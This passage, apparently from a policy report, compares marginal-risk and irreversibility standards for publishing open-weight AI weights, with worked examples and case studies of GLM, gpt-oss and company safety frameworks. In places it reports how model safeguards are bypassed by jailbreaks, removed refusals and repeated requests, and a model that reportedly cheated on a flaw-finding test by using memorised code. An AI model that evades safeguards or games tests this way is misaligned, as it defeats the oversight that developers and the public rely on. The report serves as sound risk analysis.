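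Publishing GLM-5.2 did not cause this gain either, since Z.ai could have trained GLM-5.3 even if it had kept the earlier weights private. The company also held back the new model's weights for two weeks to test it. The case supports one part of the argument for wide margins, that a model can score far below what its base model makes possible when it is released, but it does not show that outsiders achieve gains of this size.

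### A gain made by outsiders

Two American companies have reported a smaller gain from training another developer's model, Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.1. Applied Compute trains models for other businesses, and Harvey sells AI to lawyers. Applied Compute's *Training a State-of-the-Art Legal Agent with Harvey* reports that the share of grading criteria the model met on Harvey's legal benchmark rose from 85.3% to 91.3%, which was higher than the scores of two leading closed models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

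The six-point gain means the model failed about 40% fewer criteria than before, but it met every criterion on only 12.6% of tasks, according to Harvey's *Training a Legal Agent with Applied Compute*. This stricter measure matters more for many kinds of misuse, because an attack with ten necessary steps can fail if one of them is wrong.

The companies changed the harness as well as the weights, and Harvey argues that training, harness and grading cannot be treated as separate problems, so the six points do not measure new skill alone. The companies also reported these figures themselves, on a benchmark that one of them created. Still, the example shows that a specialist firm with no part in a model's original training can make it outperform leading closed models at a particular job. Legal work is harmless, but the same method could be applied to harmful subjects.

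Other improvements between model versions are harder to interpret. GLM-5.2 scored 19 points higher than GLM-5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but Z.ai had also changed the model's architecture, so further training doesn't explain the whole difference. *Beyond the Binary* describes an update to DeepSeek's R1 that brought it back close to the best closed models, but doesn't give scores from before and after the update.

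To measure the gain more cleanly, testers could score one published model thoroughly on a fixed set of tests at release, then score the best modified copies a year later. They would also have to rerun the original model with the newer tools. Otherwise they could not tell how much of the gain came from changes to the weights.

### More time and better tools

Results on ExploitGym allow a rough comparison between training a model further and letting it work longer. GLM-5.2 completed 29 tasks in two hours and 39 in six, while GLM-5.3 completed 105 in two hours and 130 in six. Tripling the time added about 34% to GLM-5.2's total and 24% to GLM-5.3's, whereas the extra training more than tripled the number of completed tasks. It isn't clear that GLM-5.2 could have matched GLM-5.3 with any realistic amount of extra time.

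Results on Z.ai's private coding benchmark are similar. At its highest effort setting, GLM-5.2 completed 23.4% of tasks, using about 96,000 tokens per task. GLM-5.3 completed 31.4% at a lower setting, using about 50,000 tokens per task. Raising GLM-5.3 to its highest setting used about 50% more tokens and added only 3.1 percentage points.

These comparisons cover time and effort within a fixed harness, but a better harness can improve results much more. AgentFlow found its browser vulnerabilities without retraining its open-weight model. Training can also change how much a model benefits from extra time. Z.ai says GLM-5 stopped finding new approaches early, so more time did not help, while GLM-5.1 kept improving over hundreds of rounds. A developer that measures the benefit of extra time on today's version may therefore underestimate the benefit for a copy that someone has trained to work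 longer.

This kind of gain requires less specialised skill than the other kinds. Anyone who can afford to run the model can let it run for longer, and anyone can download a new harness once a programmer publishes it. A developer can anticipate part of the gain by testing with generous time limits and the best harness available.

### From one skilled group to everyone else

Suppose that method $m$ would raise a model's score to $s(m)$ and would cost a particular person $c(m)$. With a budget of $b$, the best score that person can get is

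$$S(b) = \max\{\,s(m) : c(m) \leq b\,\}.$$

When a skilled group publishes its modified copy of a model, $c(m)$ falls for everyone else from the cost of training to the cost of downloading and running that copy. In a hypothetical case, a model solves 40 tasks as released and 55 after \$2 million of further training. At first, someone with \$1,000 can use the model to solve 40 tasks. If the group that paid for the training uploads its version, the same person can solve 55, provided that \$1,000 is enough to run it.

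The group doesn't have to intend any harm. It also doesn't have to tell the original developer, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out. Z.ai acknowledged before publishing GLM-5.3's weights that it could not control how people would modify them, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Hugging Face's page for GLM-5.3, a very large model, listed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions, but only 3 versions that somebody had trained further. Most contributors had made the model easier to run, and very few had tried to change what it could do. The counts leave out private copies and files on other sites, so they don't rule out a better version that its makers have kept private.

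Running costs still limit who benefits. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. An amateur would have to rent a cluster or find a company willing to host the modified version. Neither is very difficult if the model has been modified to work as a legal assistant, but a reputable host might refuse one openly trained for attacks. These limits don't apply to a model small enough to run on a laptop.

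Owners of improved models may also have reasons not to share them. A company that spent heavily on a better legal model may prefer to sell access, and a government that trained a hacking model would probably keep it secret. The gains most likely to reach everyone are therefore cheap ones, such as removing a model's refusals, and expensive ones that their makers choose to publish, as Z.ai did.

A developer setting a margin should therefore ask who might improve the model and whether they would release the result.

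## Marginal compared with what?

In a hypothetical example, a developer fine-tunes its new model as an attacker would, and the model solves 55 of 100 dangerous test tasks. The developer will publish the weights if they add no more than 5 tasks to what people can already do. Amateurs with a search engine solve 20. The best published model solves 48 as released and 52 after the same fine-tuning. The best hosted model solves 58 for anyone who gets past its safeguards.

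| What the developer counts as already available | Best existing score | Added by the release | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engines and other tools without AI | 20 | 35 | Withhold |
| Published models, as released | 48 | 7 | Withhold |
| Published models, fine-tuned like the new one | 52 | 3 | Publish |
| Published models and jailbroken hosted models | 58 | −3 | Publish |

Let $B$ be the baseline and $S_b$ the best score people can get from item $b$ in it. The release adds

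$$\Delta_B = S_{\text{new}} - \max_{b \in B} S_b.$$

Adding an item to $B$ can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a longer list never makes a release look riskier. A developer that wants to publish therefore has a reason to include as many items as it can.

### Before AI or after it

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, a 2025 workshop paper, separates two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming that people have only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. The paper reviewed AI developers' safety policies and found that they did not consistently specify which kind they used.

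*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers still use different baselines, and some compare their models with human performance. That comparison helps show whether a model could substitute for an expert, but not whether people could already get the same help elsewhere.

Even "pre-AI" has more than one meaning. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world in which attackers use no language models at all. Its researchers estimate each part of an attack scenario from historical rates, past incidents and expert judgement, then estimate how much language models add. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a less strict baseline. One of its thresholds concerns models that could replace the scarce specialists a team would otherwise need to develop a new biological or chemical weapon. A footnote gives an example of the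 baseline for that comparison, a world with only the best AI models of 2023, which already included chatbots.

Some risks have no pre-AI counterpart. People could not lose control of an advanced AI system before such systems existed, so the pre-AI baseline for that risk is zero and its marginal risk equals its absolute risk.

A pre-AI baseline shows how much AI as a whole, including the new model, has added to a danger, while a post-AI baseline shows how much one more release adds. Withholding a model doesn't remove the ones people already have, so the post-AI figure is the better estimate of what a single release decision can change, though it doesn't show how much the danger has already risen.

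A post-AI baseline also needs a rule about whose models count. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) notes that it is unclear whether a company should include its own earlier systems or only its competitors'. A company that includes its own can release one dangerous model and then use it to justify releasing the next.

A baseline that includes systems competitors are only expected to release is worse. Two developers could each plan to publish equally dangerous models and argue that their own release adds no risk because the other's is coming. Both would then publish, even if neither would have done so alone. Counting only systems people can already use avoids this circular reasoning, though it ignores how soon a rival would have published anyway.

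### Should hosted models count?

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss show how much the choice of baseline can matter. On SecureBio's biology tests, the fine-tuned model added a little to what DeepSeek R1 offered. It added nothing on average when the baseline also included the hosted model o3.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* treats the non-refusing version of o3 as an upper bound on what an attacker could get from the hosted model, whether by jailbreaking it or by splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking parts. Using an upper bound is cautious when testing the new model, but using one as the baseline understates marginal risk, because it credits attackers with help that many of them could not obtain. OpenAI had another use for the comparison, since it had already judged o3 to be below its High threshold, but a developer estimating marginal risk should measure what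 attackers get from a hosted model with its safeguards on.

Hosted models may also not stay in the baseline, because their developers can fix a jailbreak or shut the model down, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. A developer that publishes weights because people can jailbreak a rival's hosted model is making a permanent decision based on a weakness that the rival might soon fix. Published weights are a firmer basis for comparison because nobody can recall those either. Hosted models should therefore count less in the baseline when a developer is deciding whether to publish weights, even if their safeguards are currently poor.

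Unequal testing can also change the decision. If the developer in the opening example fine-tunes only its own model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it withholds the model, but if it fine-tunes its rivals' models as well, it publishes. A developer that accepts a rival's marketing claims without testing them may make the opposite error, setting the baseline too high and publishing a model that adds a good deal of risk.

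The most even comparison in OpenAI's study was between the released gpt-oss without a browser and the other open models, all tested without further training. On most tests, at least one of the other models scored at or near gpt-oss's level. This supports the conclusion that gpt-oss added little as released, but it is weaker evidence about what each model could do after an attacker had trained it. A developer that can't afford to fine-tune every rival could fine-tune the strongest one or two, since only the best score in the baseline affects the result.

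### Twelve acceptable releases

Suppose every developer compares its new model with the best existing one and publishes if the release raises the risk by no more than 4%. If twelve releases in a row each use the full allowance, the risk grows from $R_0$ to

$$R_{12} = R_0 \times 1.04^{12} \approx 1.60\,R_0.$$

The risk is 60% higher, even though every release passed the test. Three developers that each published four such models a year would reach that increase in one year.

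Twelve increases of 4% of the original level would add up to only 48%. The rest comes from each release raising the baseline from which developers calculate the next 4%. By the twelfth release, the rule allows an increase equal to about 6.2% of the original risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends against stating increases as percentages, pointing out that 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more from shark attacks. A fixed limit on each increase, stated in expected deaths or dollars, would stop the allowance from growing, but the total risk would still rise with every release.

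The 4% rule is also easy to get around. A developer with a model that would raise the risk by 60% could release the same advance in twelve smaller steps. Testing errors make this problem worse. If each release really raises the risk by 6% but testers measure only 4%, the risk doubles after twelve releases.

Outsiders can also raise the baseline risk between releases. When somebody publishes an improved copy of an existing model, the next developer can include that copy in its baseline. This makes the next release look safer, even though no developer decided that the increase in risk was acceptable.

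*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes judging an open-weight model only against earlier open-weight releases as "a slippery slope" that could lead to exponential growth in risk. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues caution that successive small increases in risk can compound into a substantial one even if each seems acceptable. OpenAI's researchers gave a similar warning in the gpt-oss study and thought that even small open-weight models might reach the High threshold if AI kept improving at about the same pace.

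The calculation shows what the rule allows, not what has happened. Many releases add less than the limit, and some add nothing. Better defences can also reduce the risk between releases, but a developer that measures only the latest increase won't know whether defences are improving as fast as models are adding risk.

European transport regulators use a comparison that is less prone to this problem. Under their rule, known by its French initials GAMAB, a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. The rule allows no increase in danger, and a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a newly published model joins the older models, which remain available.

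### When a rival has weaker safeguards

Some companies use the comparison to decide how well to protect their own models. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) studied these policies in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and at least six explicitly or implicitly considered risk relative to competitors.

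| Company | What the comparison could affect | Conditions in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The safeguards it requires | A rival has passed, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards; Anthropic acknowledges the overall risk and urges the US government to act |
| OpenAI | The safeguards it requires | A rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards; OpenAI confirms this, announces the change, finds no meaningful increase in overall risk and stays more protective than the rival |
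| Google DeepMind | Its security levels | For example, publicly available models with similar capabilities have weaker security |
| Meta | Whether a model counts as critical | A catastrophic scenario would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | How it rates a model's capability | It considers what the model adds to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | Whether a model crosses a threshold | The model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

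Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism as soon as the company published it. Its conditions are still the most detailed of the six. The clause is in the section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* on safeguards, not the one on measuring capabilities. A rival's release could therefore change how OpenAI protects a dangerous model without changing whether OpenAI classifies it as dangerous.

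Meta's definition makes the comparison part of the danger threshold. If two public models could each enable the same catastrophe, removing one would not prevent it, so neither would count as critical.

These clauses mostly concern companies that host their models, but an open-weight release could trigger them. Anyone can remove the safeguards from published weights, so a hosting company could argue that a rival has released a dangerous model without comparable protection, and then weaken its own safeguards. Williams and colleagues raise this possibility in connection with Meta. A developer estimating the marginal risk of publishing weights should therefore include the risk added if other companies lower their safeguards in response.

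To use such a clause properly, a company has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as its own, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk. Companies struggle to determine how dangerous even their own models are. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it added stricter protections without determining whether the model needed them. Companies may also keep some of their safeguards secret from competitors. A company can check an open-weight rival more easily, since it can download the model and try to remove its safeguards.

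The effect on total risk is harder to establish, whether the rival's model is open or hosted. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues identify conditions under which a company could lower its safeguards without increasing the total:

- Attackers know about the rival's dangerous model.
- They can switch to it easily.
- They gain nothing from using both models together.

They regard the first two as questionable and the third as unlikely. An attacker might know of a famous chatbot but not a more capable open-weight model, or might lack the equipment to run it. Two models with different strengths can also do more together than either can alone. The formula $\Delta_B$ does not account for this because it compares only the best individual scores.

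The excuse is even weaker for accidents. If one company's chatbot gives harmful medical advice, a second company that lowers its standards exposes more people to such advice. If two models each carry an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%.

Williams and colleagues also worry that safeguards could weaken even if companies assessed every case correctly. One careless company could prompt the others to lower their safeguards quickly, or many small reductions could accumulate without anyone noticing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has suggested that companies harmonise their use of marginal risk, but Williams and colleagues say it remains unclear what companies should agree on. They leave detailed remedies to later briefs and advise against treating the practice as an accepted standard in the meantime.

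### What changed after October 2025

Anthropic rewrote its clause in February 2026. Under the old policy, the company committed to strict future safeguards but could relax them if rivals fell short. Under the new one, it starts with weaker safeguards and will adopt the stricter ones if other companies do so or if it has a clear lead, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place.

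The July 2026 version keeps this approach. Anthropic argues that if one company paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

This change is larger than it may seem, because Anthropic previously had to point to a rival's poor safeguards before lowering its own planned ones. Now its stricter plans take effect only if conditions are favourable, so it can do less without invoking an exception. But Williams and Freund note that Anthropic didn't lower any safeguards already in place, and that it promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective ones if the costs were comparable. They also think the old clause gave the company an incentive to claim that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. On balance, they would rather Anthropic say honestly what it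 will do than make a promise it would probably break.

Anthropic also now publishes regular Risk Reports that assess both overall and marginal risk. If a decision to proceed depends partly on marginal risk, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.

The other policies show less sign of change. In September 2025, Google DeepMind removed a sentence that made its adoption of safeguards depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones, but it kept milder language to the same effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to severe risks and mentioned no change to the clause on competitors.

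### Can every developer blame the others?

Suppose five developers each have an equally dangerous model, and publishing one or more of these models would cause a total of 100 units of harm. If all five publish, together they cause 100 units of harm, but the marginal risk of each release is zero because the same harm would have happened without it.

Critics of the marginal risk standard find this unacceptable. People don't usually excuse someone for endangering others just because somebody else is doing the same. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. No single mine could have saved the worker by taking precautions. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold every mine liable.

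The reply is that a decision should depend on the difference it makes. If four equivalent models are already public, withholding the fifth protects nobody and deprives people of its benefits. The developer might avoid feeling responsible, but an attacker would download one of the other four. The asbestos case also differs because each mine could have stopped exposing its workers, while the first four developers can no longer withdraw their weights.

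This reply is convincing only when the other models are already public. If all five developers are still deciding, each one's excuse depends on a prediction that the others will publish, and an agreement among them or a law could make that prediction false. If all five publish, together they add all 100 units compared with none of them publishing. The marginal-risk standard gives the right answer here if somebody applies it to the group, but not if each developer applies it alone.

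Developers rarely publish at the same moment. If the models are equivalent, the first developer to publish adds all the harm and can't blame those who follow. Responsibility is harder to assign when each release makes the situation slightly worse, as in the series of twelve, because no single release turns a safe situation into a dangerous one.

Developers can also wrongly claim that a new open-weight model adds no risk because a similar one is already available. If two laboratories handle the same virus carelessly, the second adds another chance of an accident. Similarly, a second model may reach new users, run on cheaper equipment or make up for a weakness in the first. Similar test scores are therefore not enough to show that the second model adds no risk.

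### How could developers fix the baseline?

One solution is to keep the baseline fixed, for example at the models available in 2023, so that developers can't justify a large increase by dividing it into small ones. In the series of twelve releases, a limit of 20% above the starting level would allow the first four, which bring the total increase to 17%, and stop the fifth, which would bring it to almost 22%.

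A fixed baseline becomes less realistic every year. Attackers in 2026 can already use models released since 2023, so a developer that relies only on a 2023 baseline might withhold a useful model that adds no risk beyond that of existing ones. Testers would also struggle to recreate the baseline, because study participants may have learned from newer AI systems. A fixed baseline is better for measuring how risk has changed over time than for deciding whether to release a particular model.

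Another repair is to limit the total as well as each increase. Let $R_n$ be the risk after release $n$, $L$ the most that one release may add, and $T$ the highest total that society will accept. The developer may publish only if

$$R_n - R_{n-1} \leq L \quad\text{and}\quad R_n \leq T.$$

The second condition prevents small increases from accumulating indefinitely, but somebody has to choose $T$ and estimate the total. Williams and colleagues note that absolute risk is harder to measure than marginal risk, because catastrophes are rare and depend on circumstances. A ceiling can also be unfair to later developers, who may be unable to publish a model that adds very little risk because earlier releases have used up the whole allowance. And a ceiling won't hold the total down if only one careful company observes it.

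Irreversibility is a reason to set the risk ceiling for open-weight models below the level society would find intolerable. Once published weights push the risk too high, only better defences can reduce it, so the ceiling has to leave time to build them.

The easiest fix is to report results against both baselines. In the opening example, the developer would report that its model adds 35 tasks to what people could do without AI and 3 to what they can do with existing open-weight models. Withholding the model would probably achieve little, since it adds only 3 tasks to what people can already do, but the total of 35 is a reason to think governments and companies need better defences whether or not the developer publishes it.

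Publishing both figures doesn't oblige anyone to act on them. Williams and Freund point out that a company could report an unacceptably high total risk, explain why it was going ahead anyway, and attract less attention than if it had paused. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* also recommends that developers be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. For open-weight models, that means choosing in advance the pre-AI figure at which they will stop publishing weights, even if the next release would add only 3 tasks.

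## When do the two standards disagree about the same model?

The two standards disagree when a model is dangerous but people could do most of the same harm without it. Such a model still needs thorough testing under the irreversibility standard, but the tests seem less important under the marginal-risk standard. The size of the disagreement depends mainly on how much of the harm would happen anyway.

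### Adding other models to the example

In the invented two-period example, a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous. Publishing its weights brings 20 units of benefit and, if the model is dangerous, causes 300 units of harm. A test detects 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones.

Now let $q$ be the share of the harm that would occur through other models if the developer withheld this one. Withholding a dangerous model prevents $(1-q) \times 300$ units of harm and gives up 20 units of benefit. Before false alarms, the test is therefore worth

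$$0.04 \times \big((1-q) \times 300 - 20\big),$$

where 0.04 is the 5% chance of danger multiplied by the 80% chance of detecting it. False alarms cost 1.9 units on average, as before.

| Share of harm that would occur anyway ($q$) | Harm added if the model is dangerous | Value of detection | Value of acting on the test, after false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 300 | 11.2 | 9.3 |
| 30% | 210 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
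| 60% | 120 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 30 | 0.4 | −1.5 |

If $q$ is above about 93%, the test has no value even without false alarms, because the developer would publish the model whatever the result. Withholding a model known to be dangerous would then lose more in benefits than it prevented in harm.

False alarms lower that threshold to 77.5%. Someone who considers only irreversibility in effect sets $q$ at zero and always acts on the alarm. In this example, the two standards therefore lead to the same decision when $q$ is below 77.5% and to opposite decisions when it is above. A more accurate test narrows the range of disagreement. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 10% to 1% raises the threshold to about 92%.

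A developer will rarely know $q$ precisely, and overestimating it can be worse than underestimating it. Suppose $q$ is either 30% or 90%. A developer that assumes 90% when the truth is 30% ignores an alarm it should obey and loses 5.7, while one that assumes 30% when the truth is 90% obeys an alarm it should ignore and loses 1.5. If the two values are equally likely, obeying the alarm is better than ignoring it by 2.1 on average, so a developer that can't tell which value is right should obey.

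The formula also favours release because it discounts the harm that other models would cause anyway, but not the benefit they would provide. If they would supply 90% of both, withholding a dangerous model prevents 30 units of harm and loses 2 of benefit, while false alarms lose 0.2. Acting on the test is then worth about 0.9, so the developer should act on the alarm after all. The developer has less reason to pay for an expensive test, because the stakes are a tenth of what they were. But to justify ignoring a warning, it has to show that its model offers benefits the others don't, such as running on cheaper equipment.

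### What if the model is dangerous in a new way?

The developer has to estimate $q$ for the case in which its model is dangerous. It can easily estimate something else by mistake, such as how closely the model resembles its rivals on ordinary benchmarks. Most models with average scores may be harmless and do nothing that existing models can't. But the test is useful only for the few that are dangerous, and they may be dangerous because they can do something their rivals can't.

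Suppose a dangerous model either has an ability that public models share, so that all the harm would happen anyway, or has one they lack, so that none of it would. If four-fifths of dangerous models have a shared ability, $q$ is 80% and detection is worth 1.6. If two-fifths do, $q$ is 40% and detection is worth 6.4. The model's general benchmark scores could be the same in both cases.

The developer can do better by running the same dangerous-capability test on the strongest public rival model. It then publishes if the rival also has the ability and withholds if not. When $q$ is 80%, this raises the value of detection from 1.6 to about 2.2, because the developer no longer withholds models whose dangerous ability is already public. A claim that a release adds little risk therefore depends on how well the developer elicits the abilities of both the new model and the baseline models.

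Even when testers are careful, a model's general score can misrepresent its ability in a specific area. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that GLM-5.2's overall abilities were similar to those of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, but its hacking abilities were similar to those of Opus 4.6, released two months later.

GLM-5.3 shows a larger difference on one specific ability. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether models could take control of which instructions a program runs. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4 of 100 randomly chosen tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 succeeded on none. Four successes are too few to prove much, but GLM-5.3 also built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, close to the 56 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview built. Kimi K3 had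 built none in government tests a few weeks earlier, though the set-ups may have differed. A developer that inferred GLM-5.3's abilities from its general score would have missed the change.

A test of the right ability can still exaggerate what a model adds. The security company Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately inserted into open-source programs. According to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), code the model remembered from training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that remembers the original code can find a flaw by noticing what has changed, but this helps much less with private software it has never seen. If GLM-5.3 is compared with a model that remembers less of the same code, it will seem to add an ability that attackers may not get.

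Memory doesn't explain all of GLM-5.3's results. Irregular also gave the model 13 simulated attacks that required several dependent stages. The model completed three of them at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

### When a new method improves every model

People who favour the marginal-risk standard have a good reply to worries about later discoveries. A better harness invented a year after a release may improve older public models as much as the new one. In that case, the absolute risk rises but the marginal risk doesn't, and withholding the new model would not have kept the harness from attackers.

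A safety margin for added risk needs to cover only the later gains that are specific to the new model, so it can be much smaller than the full elicitation gap. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a Lyptus Research study in which raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget from two million tokens to ten million increased its time horizon on hacking tasks from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human expert time, that it completes half the time. If rival models gain as much from a larger budget, the margin doesn't have to cover that gain.

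But the gains may be unequal. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran several models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, with a limit of 100 million tokens. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. Testers using a small enough budget would have found the two models equal.

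### Four models to compare

The table compares the standards' verdicts on four hypothetical models, assuming that testers have elicited the new model and its rivals equally well.

| New model's dangerous abilities | Marginal-risk standard | Irreversibility standard | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly weaker than those of public open-weight models | Publish after a brief check | Publish once tests confirm that it is weaker, with room for later gains | Small |
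| Equal to them | Publish if it adds no new users or abilities | Test for abilities that the comparison missed | Over how much more to test |
| Stronger than them, weaker than those of hosted models | Depends on what attackers can get from hosted models | Test as an attacker would, with a wide margin | Potentially large |
| Beyond those of every available model | Test thoroughly; rivals provide no excuse | Test thoroughly, with the widest margin | Small |

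A model is easiest to judge when it is weaker than one that is already public. When Amazon published the weights of Ergo on December 1, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro had been public for almost four weeks. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives Ergo 323 points on an index of general ability and Kimi 337. A developer in this position can save much of the testing effort, but it still has to check each dangerous ability.

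If the new model only equals its public rivals, the disagreement is about how sure the developer needs to be. OpenAI's gpt-oss was roughly in this position in biology, and both standards supported its release because it also stayed below OpenAI's danger threshold. If it had crossed the threshold without adding to the risk from models already public, the marginal-risk standard would have favoured releasing it. Supporters of the irreversibility standard could have objected that equal scores on a few tests don't establish equal danger.

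When a model is far more capable than all others, its added risk is nearly the same as its absolute risk, so the marginal-risk standard is no more lenient than a test of absolute risk. The two standards can still disagree after the model passes its tests, because the irreversibility standard may require further study or a period of hosted use before release.

The hardest model to judge is one that is more capable than every public open-weight model but less capable than the best hosted ones. GLM-5.2 was in this position for hacking in June 2026. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Whether releasing such a model adds much risk depends on how much the hosted models already help attackers.

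### Can attackers use the hosted models?

Suppose a hosted model could be used to cause all the harm in the example, but its safeguards prevent 90% of it. The share that would occur anyway, $q$, is then 10%, and acting on the test before publishing an equally capable open-weight model is worth 8.1. A developer that compared only the two models' abilities would set $q$ at 100% and conclude that the test was worthless.

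*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an article by Anthropic researchers, describes a real example. It reports that the company gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because the model could build sophisticated attacks by itself. GLM-5.3 had a similar ability, and anyone could download it. In simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against safeguarded Claude models. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious users could do, even though a hosted model already had a similar ability.

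Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its tests of simple techniques don't show what a skilled attacker could get out of Claude. But outside tests support its account of open-weight models. Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 refused none of its attack tasks. AISI got around DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by repeating the request a few times.

Attackers may also prefer a weaker model that nobody can watch them use. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal groups don't depend on one exceptionally difficult task. A private AI agent could help them at many stages, from breaking in to spreading through a victim's network. This argument about how criminals work doesn't measure harm, but it is a reason not to base $q$ only on the hardest task each model can solve.

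Price also matters. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on its simulated networks cost about \$85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, \$46 with GLM-5.2 and \$1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 71 attempts with DeepSeek, though each would probably get less far.

Developers can also overestimate how available an open-weight model is. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, covering a Mozilla report, says Kimi K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes and Mozilla's suggested set-up uses at least 64 processors. The best open-weight model that fits on one processor scored 23 points below the best overall on a general index. A government could run Kimi K3, but someone with a single machine would have to rent equipment or use a much weaker model. Developers should therefore estimate $q$ separately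 for the main groups of attackers. A small model could help an amateur a great deal even if it adds almost nothing for a government.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Even if attackers can't use today's hosted models, they may soon be able to download a similar model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

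The range combines results from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months earlier. On the simulated network attack, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been among the best closed models at hacking, so DeepSeek's lag on longer attacks may be more than seven months. AISI puts less weight on the simulated networks because it had fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models, so their true lag could be shorter.

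Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed models in general ability by an average of four months. For each day from January 1 to May 28, it took the best open-weight model and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not significantly better. This test is generous to open-weight models, which can be somewhat worse without being significantly worse. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew to six months. That figure is more useful to a developer predicting when an equivalent model will appear.

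Epoch thought its method might still understate the lag, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and companies don't release all their best closed models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers often use outside hosting companies, some of which may run the open-weight models badly.

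Later estimates of the open-weight lag vary by subject and date. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a separate Epoch index on which GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model. Raschka found a much shorter lag in general ability. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4 and 93 days behind by December 3, although neither Kimi nor the closed model it matched had changed. The lag grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model, so a single figure can make the next release seem closer or further away than it is.

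These figures are most relevant to a developer whose new model is as good as the best hosted ones. A rival may come sooner if the model is only slightly better than existing open-weight models. AISI called GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, the best open-weight model at hacking it had tested. Moonshot AI planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3 at the end of July, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi did better than GLM-5.2 at hacking. But GLM-5.3 still led Epoch's hacking index in mid-October, about seven weeks after its weights came out, so a developer can't assume that a rival will arrive within weeks.

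A past lag is also uncertain evidence of how soon open-weight models will match a new ability. AISI warned in July that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview less than five months after that jump. Another ability might take much longer to copy, for example if it depends on data only one company has.

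### Harm brought forward

If an equivalent open-weight model will appear anyway, publishing now mainly makes the harm start earlier. Suppose the 300 units of harm would occur evenly over the 30 months before defences catch up, or 10 units a month. If a rival would publish an equivalent in four months, the release adds 40 units and $q$ is about 87%. If the rival needs seven months, the release adds 70 units and $q$ is about 77%.

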